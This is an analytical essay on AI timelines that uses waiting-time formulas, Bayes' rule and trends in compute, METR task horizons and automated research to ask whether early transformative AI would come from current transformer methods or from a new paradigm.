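*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) derives the waiting-time formula without the random-moment assumption, from a constant but unknown rate. Suppose that a successor has the same chance k of arriving each year, and that every value of k from zero up to some maximum seems equally likely at first. Each year without a successor is evidence against the higher values. Averaged over k, the chance of surviving T years is roughly proportional to 1/T. The chance of lasting from year T to year T + t is then about T/(T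 + t), which is the waiting-time formula. The longer the transformer survives, the more evidence we have that it was probably hard to replace all along, even if it doesn't become harder to replace as it ages.

The rate of discovery in AI is unlikely to be constant. Discovery slows as easy ideas run out, but speeds up as more people look for new ones. Alexander says these two effects usually come close to cancelling out in science. But the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, so he expects the next paradigm to come sooner than the rule predicts. Automated AI research could bring it even sooner.

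By Ord's mathematics, if the underlying rate rises in proportion to the method's age, the chance of survival is the square of what it is under a constant rate. For transformers over four years, the chance of a successor is then 1 − (9/13)², or 52%, rather than 31%. If the rate rises exponentially, the rule no longer works. An exponential rise is a realistic possibility, because the number of machine-learning papers published each year has roughly doubled every two years, according to 80,000 Hours. If every paper since 2017 had the same small chance of containing the successor, papers would be a better unit than years. If papers keep doubling at that rate, about 76% of all the papers from 2017 to 2030 would still be unwritten in 2026, so the four-year chance of a successor would also be 76%. That is almost certainly too high, since good ideas get harder to find. Still, the estimate depends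 heavily on whether one counts years or papers.

Tom Davidson faced the same choice in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, his report for Open Philanthropy on when AGI will arrive. He starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which is closely related to the waiting-time formula and treats each year as a trial with an unknown chance of success. With 1956 as the first year of AI research, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson considers this too high because the rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year. If that first chance is 1 in 300, the result falls to 4%. Counting researcher-years or compute instead of calendar years then raises the estimates by a factor of two to four.

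His correction can be applied to paradigms. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/X, the simplest version of his method gives

P = t / (T + X − 1 + t).

Someone who thought in 2017 that the transformer's successor had a one-in-ten chance of appearing within a year would now give it a 4/(9 + 9 + 4), or 18%, chance of appearing within the next four years, before allowing for any adoption lag. The plain waiting-time formula gives a higher figure because it assumes that a brand-new method could easily disappear almost at once.

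The physicist Carlton Caves objects to the rule more fundamentally in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). At a random moment, half of all things are in the first half of their lives, but he points out that this does not give a particular thing of known age a 50% chance of lasting as long again. In 1999 he offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six dogs, all over ten years old, that it would not live to twice its age. He offered Gott two-to-one odds, although Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets. The rule failed because it ignores what everyone knows about roughly how long dogs live. Caves accepts it only for things with no identifiable time scale, and notes that most human institutions and creations have one.

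AI research has time scales too, such as the years it takes to build a data centre or train a researcher, and the date at which growth in compute is likely to slow. But these are much less informative than a table of dog lifespans, because there have been only a few paradigms in AI and people disagree about when each began. Ord regards the rule as a good starting estimate when little else is known, which seems true here. For an advance as large as the transformer, a starting range of about 20 to 35% over four years covers the more plausible of the assumptions above. The chance of a break is lower if developers can add the advance to existing models.

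Caves also observes that watching how something develops usually helps more than refining the initial estimate. The most useful evidence about AI paradigms would be a slowdown in the gains from larger training runs, a new design that beats transformers at equal cost in tests of increasing size, or a leading company committing a large part of its compute to such a design.

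## Check what a short forecast already assumes

Many forecasters who expect transformative AI soon arrived at their date by extrapolating the progress of today's models. Using such a date as evidence that current methods will produce transformative AI is circular, because the forecaster already assumed they would.

Suppose a model gives transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving within five years if current methods are the ones that succeed. A reader thinks there is a 70% chance that they are, and gives early arrival only a 5% chance if they aren't. The reader's overall chance of early arrival is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.05, or 43.5%. Current methods account for 42 of those 43.5 points, so the reader can put the chance that current methods will have produced transformative AI, if it comes early, at about 97%.

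But the reader's overall confidence in current methods is still 70%, the weighted average of 97% in the early futures and about 50% in the late ones. It would be a mistake to treat the model's 60% as news that AI is coming early and raise the 70% because of it. The model assumes that current methods succeed, so it offers no evidence that they will. The 97% also depends heavily on the 5%, which comes from the reader's own view of how fast a new method could reach the frontier.

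### Forecasts that extend current trends

The trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete is the simplest example. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task, in human working time, that it is expected to complete with a given reliability. METR gives AI agents a large set of software tasks, estimates how each agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It then plots these lengths against the models' release dates.

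METR published its latest version in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. A working year is about fifty times as long, or between five and six doublings. At that rate, models would be able to finish year-long tasks around the middle of 2028.

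The systems behind METR's trend are all language models, from GPT-2 onwards, although METR's definition doesn't mention neural networks and METR could test any kind of system. To extend the trend, a forecaster has to assume either that language models will keep improving at the same rate or that a successor will take over with little interruption, as Scott Alexander expects if they stall. Only the first assumption favours the view that transformative AI will be built by current methods.

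The date is uncertain too, partly because of how METR measures difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of a few minutes, so this may explain part of the apparent acceleration in 2024, but probably not all of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, also found a 90% acceleration in its own capabilities index in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared.

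Errors in the human completion times matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. A systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but at the current doubling time that would shift a forecast by only about four months.

A larger uncertainty is whether success on these tasks carries over to ordinary work. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's records of their own research work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons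 were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap amounts to about a year and a half of progress if real-world horizons grow as fast as METR's, but Naam reports that OpenAI's real-world horizons grew much more slowly between June and October.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a more elaborate model. The group treats AI progress as growth in "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and estimates how much of it AI systems need before they can take over programming and, later, research. This estimate relies on continuity, because the group assumes that enough effective compute will produce those abilities.

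The group's dates have moved quickly. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the newest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group also now puts the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65%.

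Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project converts these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Its earlier model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

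Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date in several ways:

- Extending the recent improvement in models' research taste, meaning their judgement about which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending staff's own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of the full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up gives a median of February 2027.

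These four estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent. All of them extrapolate from the recent progress of language models, and most rely on evidence from one company. If the methods stalled, all four would be wrong.

The evidence for the speed-up also has other possible explanations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company has good reason to give its researchers more computing power when they become more productive. Allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same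 in late 2025. Anthropic may have received the same gain from reinforcement learning a year later. Either explanation would make the 2027 date less likely, but under both, the progress would still come from current methods.

Benjamin Todd's article for 80,000 Hours combines several trends. Frontier AI companies earn about $100 billion a year, and their revenue has grown more than threefold a year for over four years. Four more years of such growth would bring it to around $10 trillion, which Todd thinks would require something close to AGI. At 2026's 5.5-fold rate, it would take less than three years. He also extends METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete with 80% reliability, from three hours in September 2026 to a month in 2028 and several years a year or two later. Very roughly, he gives a 40% chance to transformative AI in the next few years, 30% to a slower path that gets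 there before 2036, and 30% to everything else. He warns that these figures can move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

Todd allows for new methods more openly than the other forecasters do. His 40% already reflects the new driver of progress he expects by 2030, so shortening his forecast further to allow for unexpected breakthroughs would count them twice.

### Forecasts that name no method

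A forecast can avoid this assumption by leaving the method open. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). His estimate doesn't depend on a particular method. Surveys that ask experts when AI will reach some level of ability usually leave the method open too.

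According to 80,000 Hours, every group of experts has shortened its estimates dramatically over the last few years. Language models improved enormously in the same years, and the experts were probably responding to those models, so their forecasts are probably not independent of current methods. Hundreds of experts who have watched the same systems improve add much less information than hundreds of separate observations would.

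The same point came up in a reply to Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who expects powerful AI to come from a different, more brain-like design. The reply argued that the success of language models is the main reason anyone holds very short timelines. If so, people who think language models are a dead end can't adopt those timelines without another reason to expect powerful AI soon, such as evidence that a rival design is already close.

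Forecasts made before language models succeeded are stronger independent evidence. Legg made one of the few such forecasts. In a blog post at the end of 2011, before AlexNet, he was already giving 2028 as the mean of his distribution for human-level AGI. This is some evidence for the date but none about the method, and it is a single forecast that people remember partly because it now looks good. His estimate of November 2026 adds less, since he made it knowing about today's models and helps lead a company that builds them.

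A forecaster can also expect AI fairly soon while believing that something important is still missing. In a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel gave AI an even chance of learning on the job as well as a person, in any white-collar work, by 2032. He saw no obvious way to build such learning into current models, but thought seven years was long enough for someone to find one. Kokotajlo replied that he gave it an even chance by the end of 2028, because AI systems would speed up the research. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, gave a similar date to Patel's, with a median of roughly 2032 for drastic change, but doubted that a new kind of learning was needed. He thought existing reinforcement learning falls short of human learning mainly in degree, because models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example.

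### Limits on compute around 2030

Early arrival also favours current methods because their rapid progress depends partly on large increases in computing power, which companies can't sustain for long. Patel wrote that the compute used to train frontier systems had grown more than fourfold a year, and that this could not continue beyond the decade because of limits on chips, power and the share of the economy that training can absorb. He concluded that AGI would come "this decade or bust", meaning that the chance of its arriving in any given year would drop sharply afterwards.

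Todd makes the same argument in more detail:

- **Money.** Companies are already spending tens of billions of dollars on clusters that could train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute in 2028. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions, which is comparable to investment in railways during the industrial revolution.
- **Chips.** The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, and they already take up about half of its most advanced capacity. After one more doubling, growth would depend on new factories, and these need machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML may be able to support growth in chip production of only about 20% a year from 2029. If chips also become 30% more efficient each year, total compute grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3, or a little over 1.5 a year, compared with about 3 now.
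- **Power.** At current sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028. Ten times as many would need 40%.

Todd also expects the supply of researchers to run short in the early 2030s. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and no field can keep growing like that for long. If only compute growth slows, he expects progress that used to take two years to take three to five. If workforce growth also slows dramatically, it might take five to seven.

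If AI brings in trillions of dollars, companies can loosen these limits by paying for more factories and power stations. TSMC has invested only $150 billion over the last five years. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so developers could pay two or three times as much for it. But new capacity takes years to build, so more money would probably lessen the slowdown without preventing it.

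The slowdown affects the link between short timelines and current methods because it hinders current methods more than their possible replacements. The yearly chance that current methods produce transformative AI should peak while compute is growing fastest, and then fall. The slowdown would also hinder a new method, since researchers need compute to test it and investors may lose interest. But a new method could use all the chips that companies had already bought, and researchers would have more reason to look for one once scaling brought smaller gains.

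Suppose, for illustration, that current methods have a 9% chance of producing transformative AI in 2029 and a new method has a 1% chance. If transformative AI arrives that year, there is a 90% chance that current methods produced it. If the chances are 3% and 2% in 2036, that figure falls to 60%. The chance that a new method produced it rises from 10% to 40%, although a new method's chance of succeeding in a given year rises only from 1% to 2%.

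### If algorithms matter more than compute

This argument would be weaker if most of the recent progress came from better algorithms rather than more compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish added that many used far fewer, as 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

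Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so a given level of ability needs about a sixth of the training compute it needed a year before. According to Epoch AI, researchers make such estimates by combining the trend in models' capabilities with data on their training compute, then calculating statistically how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from software. Todd uses a lower figure of threefold a year.

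These estimates allow a rough test of the peak. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold. Capabilities tend to rise by a similar amount each time effective compute multiplies by a given factor, so the two contributions should be compared on a log scale. On that scale, algorithms supply 56% of the growth, or 44% using Todd's figure. If growth in training compute fell to 1.5-fold a year while algorithms kept improving sixfold, effective compute would grow ninefold a year, which is 69% of the old pace on a log scale (ln 9 / ln 24). The yearly chance of arrival would then decline gently after 2030 instead of collapsing.

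But algorithms probably wouldn't keep improving at the old rate, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If research compute grows threefold a year and the workforce by 40%, the combined input roughly doubles each year. If compute growth falls to 1.5-fold, the combined input grows only 1.44-fold, which is 54% of the old rate on a logarithmic scale. If ideas also keep getting harder to find, so that steady progress requires steadily growing input, algorithmic progress slows about as much, from sixfold a year to about 2.6-fold. The overall pace then falls to about 43% of what it was.

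Some algorithmic gains also depend more directly on growth in compute, because they are larger in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The previous year's algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. At the previous year's scale of 10²⁵, the new algorithms match what the old ones could do with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of only 2.5 times. The difference would disappear if compute stopped growing. Davidson thinks the effect is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time.

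So there is still a peak, but it is lower and broader than "this decade or bust" suggests, and it may come later. A training run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would use about 2 × 10²⁷ operations, at least twenty times as many as most of the Claude models of 2026 used. Anthropic could therefore keep enlarging its training runs for some time after growth in total compute slowed, if it was willing to take chips away from research and customers. This calculation assumes that human researchers still do most of the work. If AI systems took over that work, labour could grow very fast even while compute did not.

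If compute grows slowly after 2030, current methods can reach transformative AI only through many more changes to the algorithms. Each change might count as an ordinary improvement to those methods, but together they could remove features that safety researchers rely on, such as readable reasoning or fixed weights.

### Questions to ask of any forecast

- Is this the chance that transformative AI arrives by a certain date, or the chance that it does so provided current methods succeed? In the second case the forecast can't raise the probability that they will.
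- What did the forecaster extend? A trend in compute assumes more about the method than a trend in revenue or task length, but today's language models shaped all three.
- Does the forecast already allow for new methods? If it does, a separate allowance for breakthroughs counts them twice.
- How broadly does the forecaster define current methods?
- Which other forecasts use the same data? Several estimates based on one company's speed-up deserve little more weight than one.
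- Did the forecaster expect the same date before language models succeeded?
- How fast does compute grow after 2030 in the forecast, and do algorithms slow down with it?
- Does the date depend on AI systems speeding up research, or on nobody deliberately slowing it down?

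## Calculate the chance of continuity for each arrival date

A forecaster first has to estimate how likely current methods are to suffice for transformative AI, when it would arrive if they do, and when it would arrive if they don't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, then gives the chance of continuity for each arrival date.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

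Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 60% is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Even a large factor can leave a hypothesis unlikely if it was unlikely enough to begin with. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Prediction and Odds* (2022) illustrates the factor with Marfan's syndrome, a genetic disease. Certain eye problems occur in 70% of people with the disease and 7% of people without it, so the factor is 10. But only one person in 15,000 has the disease, so someone with the eye problems still has less than a 0.1% chance of having it.

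You can turn odds back into a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the two. Odds of 3 to 4, the example in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, become 3/7, or 43%.

Here the hypothesis is that current methods suffice, and the evidence is that transformative AI arrives in a particular period.

### A worked example

The inputs in this example are illustrative and don't come from any forecast. The prior, which is the probability that current methods suffice before the arrival date is known, is 60%. If they do suffice, transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving before 2029, a 50% chance from 2029 to 2036 and a 20% chance later. If it requires a break from current methods, the chances for the same periods are 5%, 35% and 60%. The example assumes that developers use current methods if those methods suffice, so the chance that current methods suffice is also the chance of continuity.

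For arrival before 2029, the calculation has four steps:

1. The prior odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1.
2. The Bayes factor is 30% divided by 5%, or 6.
3. The new odds are 1.5 × 6, or 9 to 1.
4. The probability of continuity is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%.

Counting futures gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 futures, current methods suffice in 600, and transformative AI arrives early in 30% of those, or 180. The other 400 require a break from current methods, and transformative AI arrives early in 5% of those, or 20. So current methods produce transformative AI in 180 of the 200 futures where it arrives early, or 90%.

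| Arrival | If current methods suffice | If a break is necessary | Bayes factor | Odds of continuity | Chance of continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 30% | 5% | 6 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 2029 to 2036 | 50% | 35% | 1.43 | 2.14 to 1 | 68% |
| After 2036 | 20% | 60% | 0.33 | 0.5 to 1 | 33% |

The strength of the evidence in the first row depends only on the ratio of 30 to 5. Someone who thinks early arrival is much less likely could use 6% and 1% instead. The overall chance of early arrival would fall from 20% to 4%, but the chance of continuity given early arrival would still be 90%. If the two columns were the same, every Bayes factor would be 1 and the chance of continuity would be 60% in every period, so there would be no coupling between arrival date and continuity.

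### Changing the inputs

| Prior | Before 2029 | 2029 to 2036 | After 2036 | Overall chance of arrival before 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 72% | 38% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 90% | 68% | 33% | 20% |
| 90% | 98% | 93% | 75% | 27.5% |

A sceptic about current methods who starts at 30% and an enthusiast who starts at 90% can agree about the coupling. Both multiply their odds by 6 if transformative AI arrives early and divide them by 3 if it arrives late. But the enthusiast expects current methods to have produced it even if it arrives after 2036, while the sceptic expects that only if it arrives before 2029. With these columns, anyone whose prior is above one in seven should think continuity more likely than not if arrival is early. A sceptic who starts at 5% would reach only 24% in that case.

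The result also depends heavily on the 5% in the second column. If it were 1%, early arrival would make continuity 98% likely, and if it were 15%, only 75%. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance of a new paradigm within three to five years, which is a reason to raise the 5%. Raising it all the way to 25% would reduce the Bayes factor to only 1.2, and early arrival would then raise the chance of continuity from 60% to 64%. But his 25% covers only the discovery of a new paradigm, not its adoption, and even an adopted paradigm might fall short of transformative AI.

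Raising the 30% means lowering other figures in the same column, because each column has to add up to 100%. A forecaster who is more optimistic about the speed of current methods might use 60%, 30% and 10% in the first column. The chance of continuity then rises to 95% for early arrival but falls to 56% for the middle period and 20% for the late one. A delay should therefore count more heavily against current methods for someone who was more confident that they would succeed soon.

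### If the years pass without transformative AI

The same futures can be used to update the estimate if transformative AI has not arrived by a given date. If it has not arrived by the end of 2028, the 200 early futures drop out. Current methods suffice in 420 of the remaining 800, so the chance that current methods suffice falls from 60% to 52.5%. If it has not arrived by the end of 2036, they suffice in only 120 of the remaining 360, or 33%. For the more optimistic forecaster with 60% in the first row, the chance has already fallen to 39% by the end of 2028.

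As time passes without transformative AI, the overall chance of continuity changes, but the chance for each arrival date in the table does not. Someone at the start of 2029 who used the original inputs would still give continuity a 68% chance if transformative AI arrived by 2036.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* repeats a common but inexact saying that Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update in. They may know which direction is more likely, but the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, must average to zero. In the example, there is an 80% chance that confidence in current methods will fall by 7.5 points by the end of 2028, and a 20% chance that it will rise by 30 points because transformative AI has arrived. Weighted by probability, the fall and the rise are each 6 points, so they cancel out.

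Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy made this kind of update, taking into account that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020 despite a sustained effort. But people usually also learn how AI has progressed in the meantime. Confidence in current methods should fall by less than 7.5 points, or even rise, if AI models kept improving on schedule until 2029 and needed a little longer, and it should fall by more than 7.5 points if their progress had stopped in 2027. Between January and April 2026, every forecaster in the collection who changed their timelines moved them earlier, evidently because the AI progress they saw counted for more than the months that had passed without AGI.

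### Published numbers for the inputs

The prior concerns whether today's deep learning will reach AGI with more compute and data, or whether AGI will take something fundamentally new. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call this question "arguably the central disagreement" in the field. They expect the best evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more, especially from whether the resulting models do well on tasks unlike those they have seen. A forecaster can use such evidence to adjust the prior before transformative AI arrives.

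In the best-known poll on the question, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 475 people took part. The remaining 24% is a share of people and can't be used as a prior, because someone who answers "unlikely" may still think the chance is 30%. The poll also asked about scaling alone, while current methods as defined here include better algorithms. Respondents answered by early 2025, before most of the progress that reinforcement learning has brought.

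Forecasts that extrapolate from today's models can inform the first column. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Brendan Halstead put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by 2035. The example allows 80% by the end of 2036. Halstead's figures are high for this purpose because an automated coder would probably come before transformative AI, and because the group assumes that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. They are low in another respect, because Halstead reduced them from the 70% and nearly 90% given by the group's model, partly to allow for unknown problems. If one of those problems is that current methods might not suffice at all, it belongs in the prior and not in the column.

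There is much less evidence for the second column. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls forecasts beyond a paradigm shift "quite vacuous", because nobody can say how much energy, compute or data an unknown method would need. The waiting-time formula from the discussion of adoption lags provides a rough check. If adoption takes one year, a successor to the nine-year-old transformer must appear within the next year to be in use by the end of 2028, and the chance of that is 1/10. If half of such advances led to transformative AI almost at once, the result would be the 5% in the table. The formula also gives an advance as large as deep learning a 38% chance of appearing within ten years, close to the 40% in the second column for the end of 2036. Both calculations are only plausibility checks, because the "half" is a guess and the second calculation allows no time for adoption.

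The columns broadly match how experts divide. The experts Sarma and colleagues call "scaling maximalists" expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" expect it in the 2030s or 2040s, and the more sceptical among them in the 2050s or later. But most paradigm shift advocates still expect AGI to come through deep learning, so their dates belong in the break column only if the forecaster defines the current paradigm more narrowly than deep learning.

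We can't use forecasts that don't specify a method to fill in either column, but we can use them to check the totals. The example implies a 64% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2036. This is consistent with 80,000 Hours, which puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%. If the probability of arrival is spread evenly over the middle period, the example's median date is mid-2034. In early 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, was about 2033, though for a less demanding definition of AGI.

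The panel of AI experts surveyed from April to May 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) was much more cautious. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The experts gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2039 if it happened before 2100, which implies roughly a 20% chance overall. Under the survey's demanding definition of AGI, a commercial system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

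No prior can reconcile that answer with the example, because even someone certain that a break is necessary would get a 40% chance of arrival by 2036 from the second column. A reader who trusts the panel has to lower the early entries in both columns. Short timelines will still be evidence for current methods if the ratio between those entries stays roughly the same.

### What the calculation leaves out

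Developers might switch methods even if current ones would suffice, for example because a new one is cheaper. They have more time to do so if transformative AI arrives late. Suppose they never switch before 2029, but do switch in a tenth of the middle futures and a quarter of the late futures in which current methods would suffice. The chance of continuity is then still 90% for early arrival but falls to 61% and 25% for the other two periods, so continuity depends more strongly on arrival date than in the simple version.

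A hybrid, such as a language model that keeps learning after release, may count as a break but needs far less time than a wholly new method, so the second column can be split in two. Suppose that, of the 400 futures that need a break, 200 need only a hybrid and 200 need a wholly new method, and that transformative AI arrives early in 9% of the first group and 1% of the second. The early futures are then 90% continuity, 9% hybrids and 1% wholly new methods. So the 10% assigned to a break in the simple version may consist mostly of additions to today's models.

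The example also assumes that transformative AI arrives eventually. If it never arrives in 80 of the 240 late futures that need a break, current methods account for 120 of the remaining 280 late arrivals, or 43% rather than 33%. The second column assumes that humans set the pace of research, which automated AI research would change.

All the inputs are judgements, so a range makes more sense than a single figure. With the priors and early entries tried above, the chance of continuity given early arrival runs from 24% to 98%.

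### Common errors

- Reading the early figure as the overall one. The 90% applies only if transformative AI arrives before 2029, which has a 20% chance in the example. Without knowing the date, the chance of continuity is 60%.
- Counting the same evidence in the prior and in the ratio. The prior has to be an average over all arrival dates. Someone who says 90% because they expect transformative AI soon has already used the early date, and multiplying by 6 again would wrongly take them to 98%.
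- Swapping the two conditional probabilities. The chance of early arrival if current methods suffice is 30%, while the chance that they suffice if arrival is early is 90%.
- Treating a forecast as an arrival. If a convincing forecast that carried no information about methods raised the chance of early arrival from 20% to 50%, the chance of continuity would become half of 90% plus half of 52.5%, or about 71%. A second forecast from the same data would add little, since Bayes factors can be multiplied together only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the truth of the hypothesis is given.

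## Correct for AI systems that do the research

The calculation so far assumes that human researchers set the pace. If AI systems take over the research, they might develop a new method in only months, so there could be time for one even if transformative AI arrives early. This is the main objection to treating short timelines as evidence for current methods.

Current methods might be good enough to automate AI research but not to transform the world. The automated researchers would then look for whatever was missing. If they did many years' worth of work in a few months, transformative AI could still arrive early, but through a break from current methods.

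Ryan Greenblatt, in his 2025 reply to Dwarkesh Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, suggested that the missing ability could be learning on the job from as few examples as the best humans need. He expected AI systems to automate AI research fully before they could do this. Daniel Kokotajlo, in his own reply, expected such learning years before Patel's date of 2032 because he thought AI would surpass human programmers around early 2028. He expected algorithms to improve faster after that, and faster still once AI did all of the research, so an advance that seems due in 2032 would arrive later in 2028.

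Kokotajlo pointed to the gradual version of this in the scenario *AI 2027*. A company retrains its model every week, and later every day, partly on data from the model's own work. It then replaces this crude method with a more elegant one. Frequent retraining would be an ordinary improvement to current methods, but the method that replaces it could be a break from them. Patel had expected plenty of warning, because he thought companies would release a crude version of such learning well before a good one. In the scenario the crude version still comes first, but it gives only months of warning.

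In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn would solve a problem that had defeated people for most of a century. Eleven months later he had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks automated research will then compress so much progress into a single year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030. Yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still says that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. So it is possible to expect transformative AI soon while believing that today's models lack something important.

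### Counting in research-years

Forecasters can correct for faster research by counting research-years instead of calendar years. A research-year is the amount of research the field does in one year at its normal pace. Two years at the normal pace followed by one at four times that pace contain 2 + 4 = 6 research-years.

Under the waiting-time formula, a successor to the nine-year-old transformer has a 3/(9 + 3), or 25%, chance of appearing within three normal years. The chance over six research-years is 6/(9 + 6), or 40%.

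| The next three years | Research-years | Chance of a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pace throughout | 3 | 25% |
| Two normal years, then one at four times the pace | 6 | 40% |
| Twice the normal pace throughout | 6 | 40% |
| Two normal years, then one at ten times the pace | 12 | 57% |

The chance of finding a successor rises more slowly than the pace of research because, under the formula, nine years without one are evidence that it is hard to find. In the last row, researchers do more work in the final year than in the previous nine together, yet they still have a 43% chance of finding no successor.

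This calculation must use the pace of the whole field. If the companies that do a third of the relevant research work twice as fast and everyone else works at the old speed, three calendar years contain only four research-years. The chance is then 4/13, or 31%.

The calculation also covers only discovery. If adoption takes a year, a method must be discovered during the two normal years to be in use by the end of the third. The chance of that is 2/11, or 18%, and the fast year doesn't raise it. If AI systems also cut adoption to three months, discoveries in the first nine months of the fast year count too. Those months contain three research-years, so the total is five and the chance rises to 5/14, or 36%. Automated research therefore makes an early break much more likely only if it speeds up adoption as well as discovery. Faster adoption may be difficult, since large training runs take weeks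 or months however quickly the researchers think.

### Reworking the table

In the worked example, if transformative AI needed a break from current methods, it had a 5% chance of arriving before 2029, 35% from 2029 to 2036 and 60% later. Suppose automated research changes these figures to 15%, 50% and 35%, but doesn't change the figures for futures in which current methods suffice.

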